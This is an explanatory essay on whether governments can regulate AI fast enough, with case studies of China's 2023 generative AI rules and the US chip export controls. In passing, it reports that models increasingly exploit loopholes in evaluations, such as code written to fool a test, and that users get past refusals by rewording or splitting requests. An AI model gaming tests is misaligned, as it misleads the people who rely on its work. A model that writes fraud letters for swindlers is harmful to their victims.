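# Can governments regulate AI quickly? The evidence against the view that law always lags

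## What does it mean to say that governments cannot keep up with AI?

The claim that governments cannot keep up with artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent form of the pacing problem, the idea that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote in the early twentieth century about technical change outrunning society's institutions, and lawyers have since said much the same about nanotechnology and the internet. Whether the claim is true matters more for AI because, in one way of thinking about AI safety, governments have a task they must finish on time.

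### Obedient AI and the work it leaves to governments

An obedient AI reliably does what its user (the person who types the request) or operator (the business that runs the product) asks, whether the request is good or bad. Misuse is harm that a person or organisation causes by using such a system exactly as they intend. Misalignment is harm from a system that acts against its instructions, or against what the person who gave them plainly meant.

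If a swindler asks a chatbot for a message that reads as if it came from a pensioner's bank, and the chatbot writes a convincing one, the chatbot has not malfunctioned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the uses criminals already make of AI, though it notes that systematic data on how common these are remains limited. If a programmer asks for code that solves a problem and gets code that merely fools the automatic test, that is a mild form of misalignment. According to the report, it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in their evaluations. The report covers fraud under "malicious use" and has a separate heading, "malfunctions", for systems that fail or escape control, which also includes ordinary errors.

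The remedies differ. Research that makes systems follow instructions more closely helps the programmer but does not stop the swindler, and may even get him a better letter.

Governments need to regulate AI quickly, the argument goes, because technical research alone cannot prevent misuse. If researchers succeed in making AI systems do as people tell them, the systems will carry out bad instructions as faithfully as good ones. Somebody must then deter people from giving bad instructions, or keep the most dangerous systems out of their hands, and only governments have the authority to do that across a whole society. But AI improves quickly, so a government that takes ten years to act will be regulating systems that no longer exist while people misuse new ones.

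Developers also train their models to obey the company over the user and refuse harmful requests, so part of the work against misuse is technical. Bengio and colleagues give reasons not to rely on this much. Developers still cannot fully prevent models from giving people instructions for committing crimes, because users get around the safeguards by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Companies also have poor incentives to prevent misuse. The victim of a fake sexual image suffers most of the harm and the developer suffers little, while a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. If companies are to refuse harmful requests even when refusing costs them money, governments will have to require it.

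Much misuse of AI, however, is already illegal. Fraud, for example, was a crime long before chatbots existed. In such cases the main need is for police and regulators to apply existing law, so legislative delay may matter less than proponents of this view assume. Delay matters more where AI makes possible something that existing law does not cover, or where punishment after the event would come too late to help.

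### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, says the pacing problem arises when a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He gives the example of nanotechnology. About fifteen years earlier, he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it, but in 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

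Marchant concludes that waiting for legislation is irresponsible, and he favours "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. But he and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The nanotechnology case is also ambiguous, because legislators may have passed no special law either because they were slow or because they thought the existing law on chemicals and products was good enough.

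Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who is wary of most technology regulation, explains the lag on the Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog. He starts from Larry Downes's 2009 formula that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. He then names three causes: advances in computing reinforce one another, people adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and government has grown more dysfunctional and less able to adapt. Only the first is about the technology. The third is about particular governments at a particular time, and if it is the main cause, the lag should vary a great deal from country to country.

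Thierer also rejects "hard" technological determinism, the view that technology develops beyond social control, arguing that too many historical examples contradict it. He points out that new technology strengthens governments as well as the people who want to evade them.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is closely related to the pacing problem. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Thierer regards the dilemma as more or less the pacing problem with a built-in remedy, which is to control technologies early in their development.

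It seems better to distinguish the pacing problem, which is a lack of speed, from the Collingridge dilemma, which is a lack of knowledge. A government that could pass a law overnight would solve its pacing problem but still face the dilemma, because it would not know which law to pass. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" of this kind for AI, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

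Rules can become outdated as AI development changes. Some rules identify the most capable models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learnt to get better results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which may weaken any threshold based only on training. So a government can act quickly and still end up with a rule that doesn't fit, and the date of a rule is only part of judging whether the government has kept up.

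### Three versions of the claim

Calling governments "too slow" requires a standard for how fast they need to act. A reasonable standard is that an effective measure arrives before the harm has become widespread or hard to reverse. The claim that governments cannot keep up by this standard has three versions of differing strength, which people often treat as one.

The strongest version of the claim is that regulation is always too slow. A single case of a government acting in time would refute it, and there are candidates in other fast-moving fields. In her 2009 essay *Governing innovation*, Sheila Jasanoff describes how Y. V. Reddy, governor of the Reserve Bank of India in the years before the financial crisis, held Indian banks to stricter standards and kept them away from the new debt products that ruined banks elsewhere. The banks' short-term profits suffered, but by late 2008 a banker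 who had criticised him said, "He saved us."

A more modest version of the claim is that regulation is usually too slow, which no single case can refute. Refuting it would require a list of harms or technologies in which governments acted in time in at least half the cases, and that list could not come from a search for successes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the US controls on chip exports and the EU's AI Act are a poor sample for this purpose. People know about them because governments acted, so the sample leaves out harms that no legislature noticed.

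The most modest version of the claim is that regulation is too slow for the harms that matter most. Testing it requires a ranking of harms, and help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks would come near the top of most lists. Whether this version is true doesn't depend on how often governments are late. If they responded in time to nineteen out of twenty kinds of misuse but missed the one that kills the most people, regulation would be too slow for the worst harms even though it was usually fast enough.

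To refute this version of the claim, one would have to show that governments had put effective measures in place against the gravest kinds of misuse before many people could attempt them. Such evidence is hard to get, because a decade without a catastrophe could result from good regulation, from luck, or from attackers who were less capable than everyone feared. This difficulty matters because the argument about obedient AI depends mainly on this version. That argument requires governments to stop the worst misuse, and a good average record does not ensure that they will.

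### Who holds the pessimistic view

Bengio and colleagues are the most prominent of the current pessimists. They write that the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change during the policy process. Because they say "typically", their claim is a version of "usually too slow". They make no policy recommendations, and they note that China, the EU and the United States have begun to implement measures that produce more evidence about risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a sharper contrast for international rules, which take years to negotiate, while AI development cycles take months or even weeks.

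Comparing release cycles with legislative cycles somewhat overstates the problem. A new model is not in itself a new harm, and a law that forbids conduct does not need rewriting each time the tools for that conduct improve, just as a speed limit does not need amending for every new car. The mismatch is a serious problem for rules that name technical details, such as the training thresholds above, but for a law against fraud it mostly makes detection and enforcement harder.

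*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) also provides limited survey evidence. It reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, a survey of experts in several rounds designed to bring out their disagreements as well as their common ground. Of the 203 people invited in April 2024, 29 took part over two rounds. The 22 who took part in the first round were eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and two people from industry.

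The panel rated the statement that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps. On a five-point scale, 45% called this likely, 36% called it very likely, and the rest chose the midpoint. Most of the panel (86%) also rated it undesirable or very undesirable.

That comes to about eighteen people in Europe in mid-2024, before most of the AI Act's duties applied. The statement is a forecast, so it does not measure how governments have done. It is also broad enough that someone who believes governments can regulate quickly might agree with it, because some gaps will surely appear in ten years even if governments deal with most of the harm.

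In the written comments, one respondent attributed the slowness to democracies' duty to consult all groups in society, which suggests that some of the delay is useful. Another wrote that the lag of regulation is "an old argument and not universally true", and pointed to the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, and to the AI Act, neither of which ties its duties to one technology. On that view, regulation states what a society expects, and new technology has to meet those expectations. A third comment, that the AI Act had taken years to draft and many people still thought it rushed and too early, illustrates the Collingridge dilemma.

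In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep European regulation fit for new developments. Respondents ranked enforcement resources highest, both for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. These resources were somewhat or very important to 84% of respondents, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI, and 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. The panel expected governments to fall behind, but thought the outcome would depend more on staff and money for enforcement than on how the law is drafted.

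### Jasanoff's objection

Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, rejects the assumption behind the pacing problem that science and technology produce new facts and devices and law supplies the rules afterwards. According to the University of Oxford's abstract of her Clarendon Law Lectures of November 2025, this "profoundly misrepresents the relations between science, technology and law". In her view, law is involved from the start because it helps to create the conditions in which people invent things and decide what inventions are for. She had already argued in her 2009 essay that law, like science and technology, is a source of innovation, and that markets do not behave responsibly without regulation.

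People sometimes summarise Jasanoff's view as the charge that the story of lagging law excuses inaction, and her own writing supports something close to this. *CRISPR Democracy*, which she wrote with Hurlbut and Saha for Issues in Science and Technology (2015), goes back to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists recommended guidelines for their own experiments in genetic engineering. The scientists concentrated on the danger that an organism might escape from a laboratory, and they left biosecurity and ethics off the agenda. According to the paper, many American biomedical scientists saw successful self-regulation as a tactic for avoiding premature legislation, and it worked. The scientists had wanted the United States to have no statute on the subject and had worked for that result, though an observer who noticed only the lack of a statute might have blamed the slowness of Congress.

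In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that the "law-lag narrative", a term they credit to Jasanoff, prevents the debate about AI governance that people ought to have, because it hides how much governments did to bring AI about. They cite the $140 million that the US National Science Foundation announced in May 2023 for seven AI research institutes. They also say that the EU left general-purpose AI out of the original scope of the AI Act, partly because large technology companies pressed for the exclusion. If that is right, Europe started late on regulating such models partly by choice.

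Times Higher Education's *The Ethics of Invention*, a review of Jasanoff's book of the same name, reports her as arguing that legal protections usually lag behind new technology. She can accept that law is often late and still deny that anything in the nature of law or technology makes it so. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at the University of Washington, makes a similar argument in an interview, ICDS's *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025), where he disputes that AI is too complex and too fast for effective regulation.

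A rule may come late because the government could not act sooner or because it did not want to. The difference matters little to the people harmed in the meantime, but it matters a lot for forecasts. An unwilling government may change its mind after a scandal or an election, while one that lacks the staff or the legal powers to act will still lack them.

### Measuring how fast a government acts

Arguments about how quickly governments regulate AI often go wrong because the two sides measure different periods. One side counts from a product launch to a published draft, while the other counts from the first research result to the first fine. Six dates are enough to distinguish these periods.

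| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An event, such as a product launch or a first public harm, gives the government a reason to act |
| First draft | The government publishes the text of a proposed rule |
| Final rule | The authority adopts the binding text |
| Application date | The duties begin to bind the people and companies they cover |
| First enforcement | Officials demand information, issue an order, refuse a licence, impose a fine or prosecute |
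| Change in the harm | The harm becomes measurably rarer or less severe |

Response time is the interval from the trigger to a binding rule, so a draft or a speech does not end it. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a similar way to measure lag for AI in robots. He measures how long the effects of a technology take to become visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. He counts a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. This is more lenient than waiting for a binding rule. Liu also warns that a government may respond quickly to the cases it sees and still have a serious lag if it sees only a small share of all cases.

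The later dates in the table distinguish a rule from compliance with it, and compliance from results. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but under the amended timetable in Liu, its main requirements for one large class of high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Until then, a company can ignore them without breaking the law. Compliance may not bring results. For example, a developer might file every document a regulator asks for while the swindlers switch to a model from somewhere else. There is little evidence on results so far. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices or actual harm.

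How long a government takes to respond can depend heavily on which event is chosen as the trigger. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound on request, a common choice is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services came into force 258 days later, on 15 August 2023. But OpenAI had opened an earlier language model, GPT-3, to outside developers in June 2020. Measured from then, the same Chinese rules took more than three years.

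The AI Act shows the same effect. It entered into force twenty months after ChatGPT's release, but more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Counting from ChatGPT makes the EU look fairly quick, but it also places the first draft nineteen months before the event that is meant to have triggered the law, although that draft did not yet deal with models like the one behind ChatGPT. The broad US controls on AI chips date from October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so any delay in introducing them has to be measured from a different event.

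Regulators sometimes act under an existing law, so there is no new rule whose date can be recorded. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT under the GDPR at the end of March 2023, four months after the launch. It could act before any new rule was made because the EU had adopted the GDPR in 2016. Doezema and Frahm, in The New Atlantis, mention the block as the kind of local measure that an EU-wide law might override. The block did not settle the matter, since Ojanen and colleagues still cite official inaction over ChatGPT's conflict with the GDPR as an example of weak enforcement. In the table, the Italian case could count as a success on the date of first enforcement, with the last row left blank.

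Measuring governments' response times from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives them all the same start date, and none of them chose it to make itself look fast. It still makes them all look somewhat faster than they were, because the technology was already several years old and some officials had been preparing for it. The release is a bad starting point for harms that already existed. Fake sexual images of real people had been spreading online for years, so for those it is fairer to start from the first public harm.

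## How quickly did China regulate generative AI?

China's binding rules on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April, 132 days after the release. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, was dated 10 July, 90 days after the draft. Companies then had 36 days to prepare before the Measures took effect.

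Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the public could comment until 10 May, and that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved the Measures internally on 23 May, less than two weeks later. The official order, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), also records that six other government bodies agreed to the Measures, but doesn't say when. If the text approved on 23 May was the one later published, the CAC finished revising the draft within six weeks of releasing it, and some of the remaining seven weeks may have been spent getting the other bodies to sign.

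Chinese officials were restricting chatbots before they had drafted a rule for them. By February 2023, according to Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they had told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but ChatGPT logins soon went on sale on the shopping site Taobao, and Sun and Zeng write that the government also acted against this trade before the Measures existed. Around the start of August, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store, which Zhang attributes to official orders.

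The CAC issued the Measures with four ministries (education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security), the broadcasting regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy. China's legislature did not vote on the Measures, which apply four statutes it had already passed, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The law firm Haldanes describes China's AI rules as a variety of "lower-tier" instruments with no comprehensive national law above them.

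That comprehensive law has been much slower. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, announced that it would start preparing a draft (Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, 2023). The government later put the plan off, and the law firm DLA Piper's guide *AI Laws of the World* still listed no such law in January 2026. The EU passed a general AI statute, the AI Act, before China did. The 258 days measure how fast a regulator can act under powers it already has.

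### What the Interim Measures require

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The 24 articles apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including foreign services that the public there can use. They do not apply to a company that builds a model for its own staff, or a university that studies one, as long as it offers nothing to the public. Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that does not comply, which in practice means blocking it.

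Providers must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must label images and video as the 2022 rules on synthetic media require. Their systems' output must uphold "Core Socialist Values". Banned content includes incitement to subversion or separatism, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and fake and harmful information.

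Article 17 imposes the heaviest duty. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Zhang treats this as a licence because the provider has to do it before launch. When she wrote, she knew of no other country that required such a licence.

Articles 9 and 14 matter most for obedient AI. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content although, as Sun and Zeng point out, the user prompts the system to generate it. Presumably a company could not defend itself by saying that its chatbot only did what the user asked. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities, which clearly include fraud, must warn, restrict or cut off that person, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. But this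 duty starts only when the provider discovers the crime, and a request for a polite letter from a bank looks much the same whether or not the person asking works for the bank. The synthetic-media rules fill part of this gap by requiring providers to review prompts and outputs, either with software or by hand.

### How the draft changed

Cai (2023), in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a Chinese lawyer's comparison, sets the draft and final text side by side, article by article. These are the differences that matter most here:

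| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in China (Art. 2) | Exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (Art. 2) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
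| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Forbidden output | Provider must filter it and, within three months, retrain the model to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Provider must promptly stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
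| Misuse by customers | Provider must suspend or end service to users who break the law or offend business ethics or social morality, for example with spam or malware (Art. 19) | Provider must warn, restrict or cut off users engaged in illegal activities, keep records and report them (Art. 14) |
| Identity of users | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such duty |
| Profiling | Providers may not profile users from what they type (Art. 11) | No such ban |
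| Over-reliance and addiction | Providers must guard against it in all users (Art. 10) | Providers must guard against it in minors (Art. 10) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and orders to correct, then suspension (Art. 21) |

Some of the requirements the CAC removed were unworkable. The April draft required companies to guarantee that output was true, but nobody knew how to build a language model that never produced falsehoods, so the draft, read literally, would have banned the product. Replacing the guarantee with a duty to take effective measures probably did the public little harm, since companies would have broken the stricter duty every day.

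The missing identity check and fine also matter less than they seem to. The draft's identity rule only referred to a requirement in the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force, and Sheehan notes that the synthetic-media rules already required users to register under their real names. A fine of 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, would have been small for a company the size of Baidu, the search firm that makes the chatbot Ernie Bot. The penalties in the four statutes still apply, and so does suspension, which is a greater threat to a large company than such a fine.

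Other changes did reduce protection. Users lost the ban on profiling, and adults lost the safeguard against over-reliance. The narrower security assessment may matter most. The phrase about public opinion may be broad enough to catch any popular chatbot, but it selects services by their political reach. A modest letter-writing service could be very useful to a swindler without influencing public opinion at all. (Tools that edit faces and other biometric features need a security assessment under the synthetic-media rules in any case.)

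The final rules on misuse by customers are looser than the draft in some ways and stricter in another. The draft would have covered conduct that was immoral but legal, and it required the provider to suspend or cut off the user. The final text lets the provider start with a warning but adds a duty to tell the authorities, which is probably more useful for catching swindlers than suspending or cutting them off.

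### Was the rule weakened to make it quick?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the softer final text to lobbying and the economy. Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published articles suggesting changes to particular provisions. Baidu, which had released Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the leadership had concluded from ChatGPT that Chinese AI was behind. The NDRC, which had not signed the earlier AI rules, signed the final Measures second, after the CAC. In the Chinese bureaucracy, the order of signatures is a sign of influence.

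On this account, the CAC weakened the rule mainly because the government wanted an AI industry, not to save time. It could have finished sooner by adopting its strict April draft, but it spent time consulting people and rewriting. The weaker text may have sped things up a little by making it easier to get signatures from agencies responsible for economic growth.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, goes further and argues that the Measures "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly encourage the industry. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that law has "expressive" powers, meaning that it can change behaviour by informing and coordinating people as well as by threatening punishment. In China, Zhang says, policy often outranks law, so investors read a new law for clues to what the leadership wants. Investors were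 nervous after the government's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, which included fines and investigations. By publishing a strict draft and then a much milder final text, the CAC signalled to them that the government now supported the industry.

She also gives a reason to expect this to last. The Chinese state makes policy for AI companies, invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little commitment to regulating them strictly. American limits on chip exports make it even more eager for them to succeed.

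Zhang's claim seems to conflict with her description of Article 17 as the world's only licence for generative AI. She reconciles the two by arguing that China controls information strictly but is lenient in most other matters. The Carnegie Endowment's account supports this. It calls the detailed technical standards that followed the Measures "still highly burdensome", and reports that the specialised CAC teams that audited companies for compliance focused strongly on whether models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

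### Why the CAC could move quickly

The Interim Measures were the third in a series of similar rules that the CAC had drafted. Of the first two, one covered the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online, and the other covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media such as deepfakes. Sheehan (2024) gives the dates of both in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*.

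| Rule | Draft | Signed | In force | Days from draft to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 126 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 301 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 90 |

The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules covered generated text as well as images, audio and video, and came into force 41 days after the release. China arguably responded in 41 days, or even before the technology arrived, but the CAC did not think the rules were good enough. Sheehan explains that officials had written them with deepfakes in mind, and that labels that work on faked videos are much less effective on text. The rules also applied only to services provided over the internet. The CAC therefore drafted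 a new regulation for almost the same applications, adding duties on training data and focusing more on text.

Much of the new regulation could refer to earlier rules. Article 12 takes its labelling duty from the deep synthesis rules, and Article 17 directs providers to the algorithm registry created by the rules on recommendation algorithms. The registry is an online database in which developers describe how they train and use an algorithm, including the datasets, and submit a security assessment. The CAC publishes a shortened version of each filing. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because regulators can reuse it each time they write a new rule.

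CAC staff had also had time to learn. When officials first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives had to resort to metaphors. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. By 2023 the officials had handled filings under two sets of rules. Eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and been approved to open their generative AI services to the public by 4 September, less than three weeks after the Measures came into force.

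China's regulation of generative AI built on years of work on recommendation algorithms. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran three articles attacking these algorithms, and the news app Toutiao in particular. The party had always been able to hold editors responsible for their choice of headlines, but Toutiao used software to choose them. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. But the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect only in March 2022, about four and a half years after the articles.

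China's regulation of deepfakes followed a similar course. In February 2019 a user known as Face Change Bro put one actress's face on another in a clip from a television series, and the video spread widely. Two months later a legislative subcommittee announced amendments to the civil code to protect people's likenesses. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and by November the CAC had issued rules requiring labels on faked audio and video. These rules came faster than the Interim Measures but did not work very well. Sheehan calls them "slapdash" and finds them vague about which applications they covered and what form the labels should take. He describes a habit among regulators, often intentional, of rushing out a rule, seeing how it works, and replacing it with a better one.

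The Cyberspace Administration of China asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which spent 2019 and 2020 running workshops, collecting examples of deepfake software and drafting standards. In December 2020 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a list of subjects for legislation and regulation over the following five years.

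People often attribute China's speed to its political system. Zhang partly supports this view, contrasting the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 with the slower pace of American and European regulators, who face long legislative processes and judicial oversight. Sheehan is more sceptical and finds no sign that President Xi Jinping took a close interest in the details of the AI rules. A draft goes from one CAC bureau to the others, then to other ministries, then to the public and back to the ministries. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation.

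China's political system only partly explains why the Interim Measures took ninety days, since the table shows that the same system took more than three times as long over the deep synthesis rules. Preparation and the urgency that followed ChatGPT must account for much of the difference. But a regulator can turn preparation into binding law more quickly when it needs no vote in a legislature and has little to fear from the courts.

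### What followed

The Measures left much to technical standards. TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, wrote basic security requirements for generative AI services, which gave developers a clearer way to comply. A recommended national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, providers filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. These figures show that companies took part and that the CAC could handle the work. They are hard to use as a measure of safety, because a rising count might mean more thorough supervision or easier approval. The Carnegie Endowment interprets the increase as a sign that the government had grown confident it could control what the models produce.

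In March 2025 regulators adopted separate rules on labelling, which took effect that September. Providers must now attach visible labels to AI-generated content and embed hidden ones in the file's metadata. China first required labels on some faked audio and video in 2019, so it took nearly six years and several attempts to reach these rules. Labels mainly help when the person who makes the content is willing to leave them on, and a scammer has good reason to remove them or use a tool that doesn't add them. Rules on AI services that interact with people in a human-like way have been in force since 15 July 2026.

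Little is known about how much these rules have reduced misuse, and a count of registered services doesn't measure it. There is better evidence of what companies did than of how the people the rules were meant to protect have fared. After the rules on recommendation algorithms, platforms added switches that let users turn recommendations off. The food-delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me loosened their couriers' deadlines, and Meituan says its algorithm now makes four estimates of the delivery time and picks the longest. Yet Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that couriers' work remains gruelling and precarious. Nobody seems to have compared the frequency of fraud and deepfakes before and after August 2023 while allowing for the tools becoming better and cheaper. Without that allowance, a rise in deepfake fraud wouldn't show that the rules had failed, because they might have kept it from rising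 further.

### Control of information and other harms

Sheehan ranks control of information first among the goals of China's AI rules, and by that standard the Interim Measures were early. They came into force when Chinese chatbots were only beginning to open to the general public, and chatbots that could influence public opinion had to pass an assessment before opening. If the harm is politically unwelcome text reaching millions of people, the government acted before that harm became widespread. This is a counterexample to the claim that regulation is always too slow, although many people outside China would not consider such text harmful.

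The same system may not work as well against fraud. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the CAC may have relaxed somewhat because a chatbot answers one person at a time. A forbidden answer about Taiwan does the party little harm if only one user sees it, whereas a social media post can reach millions. But a swindler can defraud a pensioner through a private message that nobody else sees. A regulator that ranks dangers by audience size will tend to give this kind of fraud low priority.

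There is some evidence that the CAC can act on other harms. In September 2020 a magazine article described delivery couriers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm, and sometimes died. Readers were furious, and advisers who helped draft the rules on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that this outcry was the reason for the provisions on workers' pay and rest, which came into force eighteen months after the article. Sheehan says the CAC is unusually responsive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. But the government did not want pressure from the couriers themselves, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

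The CAC responds to harms that cause an outcry as well as to those that threaten the party. Many kinds of misuse don't cause an outcry or threaten the party until late. Zhang expects the Chinese government to act decisively once a danger from AI is clear and present, since inaction would damage its legitimacy. She worries about dangers that remain speculative until they happen, because the harm may be irreversible by the time senior officials recognise it. She thinks the resulting lag could be worse in China than in the West.

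The measures against catastrophic risks that the Carnegie Endowment describes are mostly at an early stage. Xi has warned of unprecedented risks from AI, sixteen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and officials have begun to pursue technical monitoring and emergency response systems. The Interim Measures forbid content that advocates terrorism or endangers national security, but they do not mention help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks by name. The CAC could probably add a test for such help to its security assessment quickly, since the filing system and the power to suspend a service already exist. But it would need specialists who can recognize dangerous biological advice, and it has had little reason to hire them because it began as a regulator of online content.

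## How quickly did the United States restrict exports of AI chips?

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the requirement took effect fourteen days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had not published a draft first. By comparison, 126 days passed between the draft of China's Interim Measures and the day they came into force.

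AI chips do a very large number of simple calculations at once, and developers link thousands of them together to train a large model. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, states that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The case for the controls did not include fraud or other everyday misuse.

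No single event prompted the October 2022 rule, so the time it took depends on the starting date. It came more than seven years after February 2015, when BIS blacklisted four Chinese organisations because it linked them to supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. Counting from May 2020, when Nvidia released the A100, the first chip powerful enough to need a licence under the rule, it took 29 months. It took three months from July 2022, when the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, told Congress about a review of policy towards China.

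The launch of the A100 seems the fairest of these starting points, because from then on there was a product to control and Chinese companies could buy it freely. By that measure, the United States took longer to restrict chip exports than China took to regulate chatbots. BIS published and applied the rule very quickly once the government had decided to act, but the decision took more than two years.

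### The law that made it possible

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of sensitive goods, software and technology and require a licence to export them.

Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them, and then usually wait thirty days before the final rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to review it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the export controls issued under it from nearly all of these provisions, including those on judicial review, so a company that dislikes a rule has little chance of delaying it in court.

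The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often uses this freedom to issue interim final rules, which bind companies at once or within days. BIS collects comments afterwards and may then amend the rule. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the October 2022 rule, officials defended this approach by arguing that Chinese buyers would have used six months' notice to stockpile equipment and parts. That is a good argument for acting before collecting comments when the goods can be stored.

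Acting quickly had drawbacks, though. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and another said BIS did not seem ready to advise the public about the rule shortly after publishing it.

The rule could also apply to chips made in Taiwan. BIS's foreign direct product rules extend American law to chips made abroad with certain American software or technology. Without this provision, BIS could have stopped very few exports, since hardly any of the chips are shipped from the United States.

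BIS can also act against particular companies. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on its Entity List, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decide together whom to add. BIS can also tell a single exporter, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain products or customers. The letter binds the exporter without BIS having to publish a rule.

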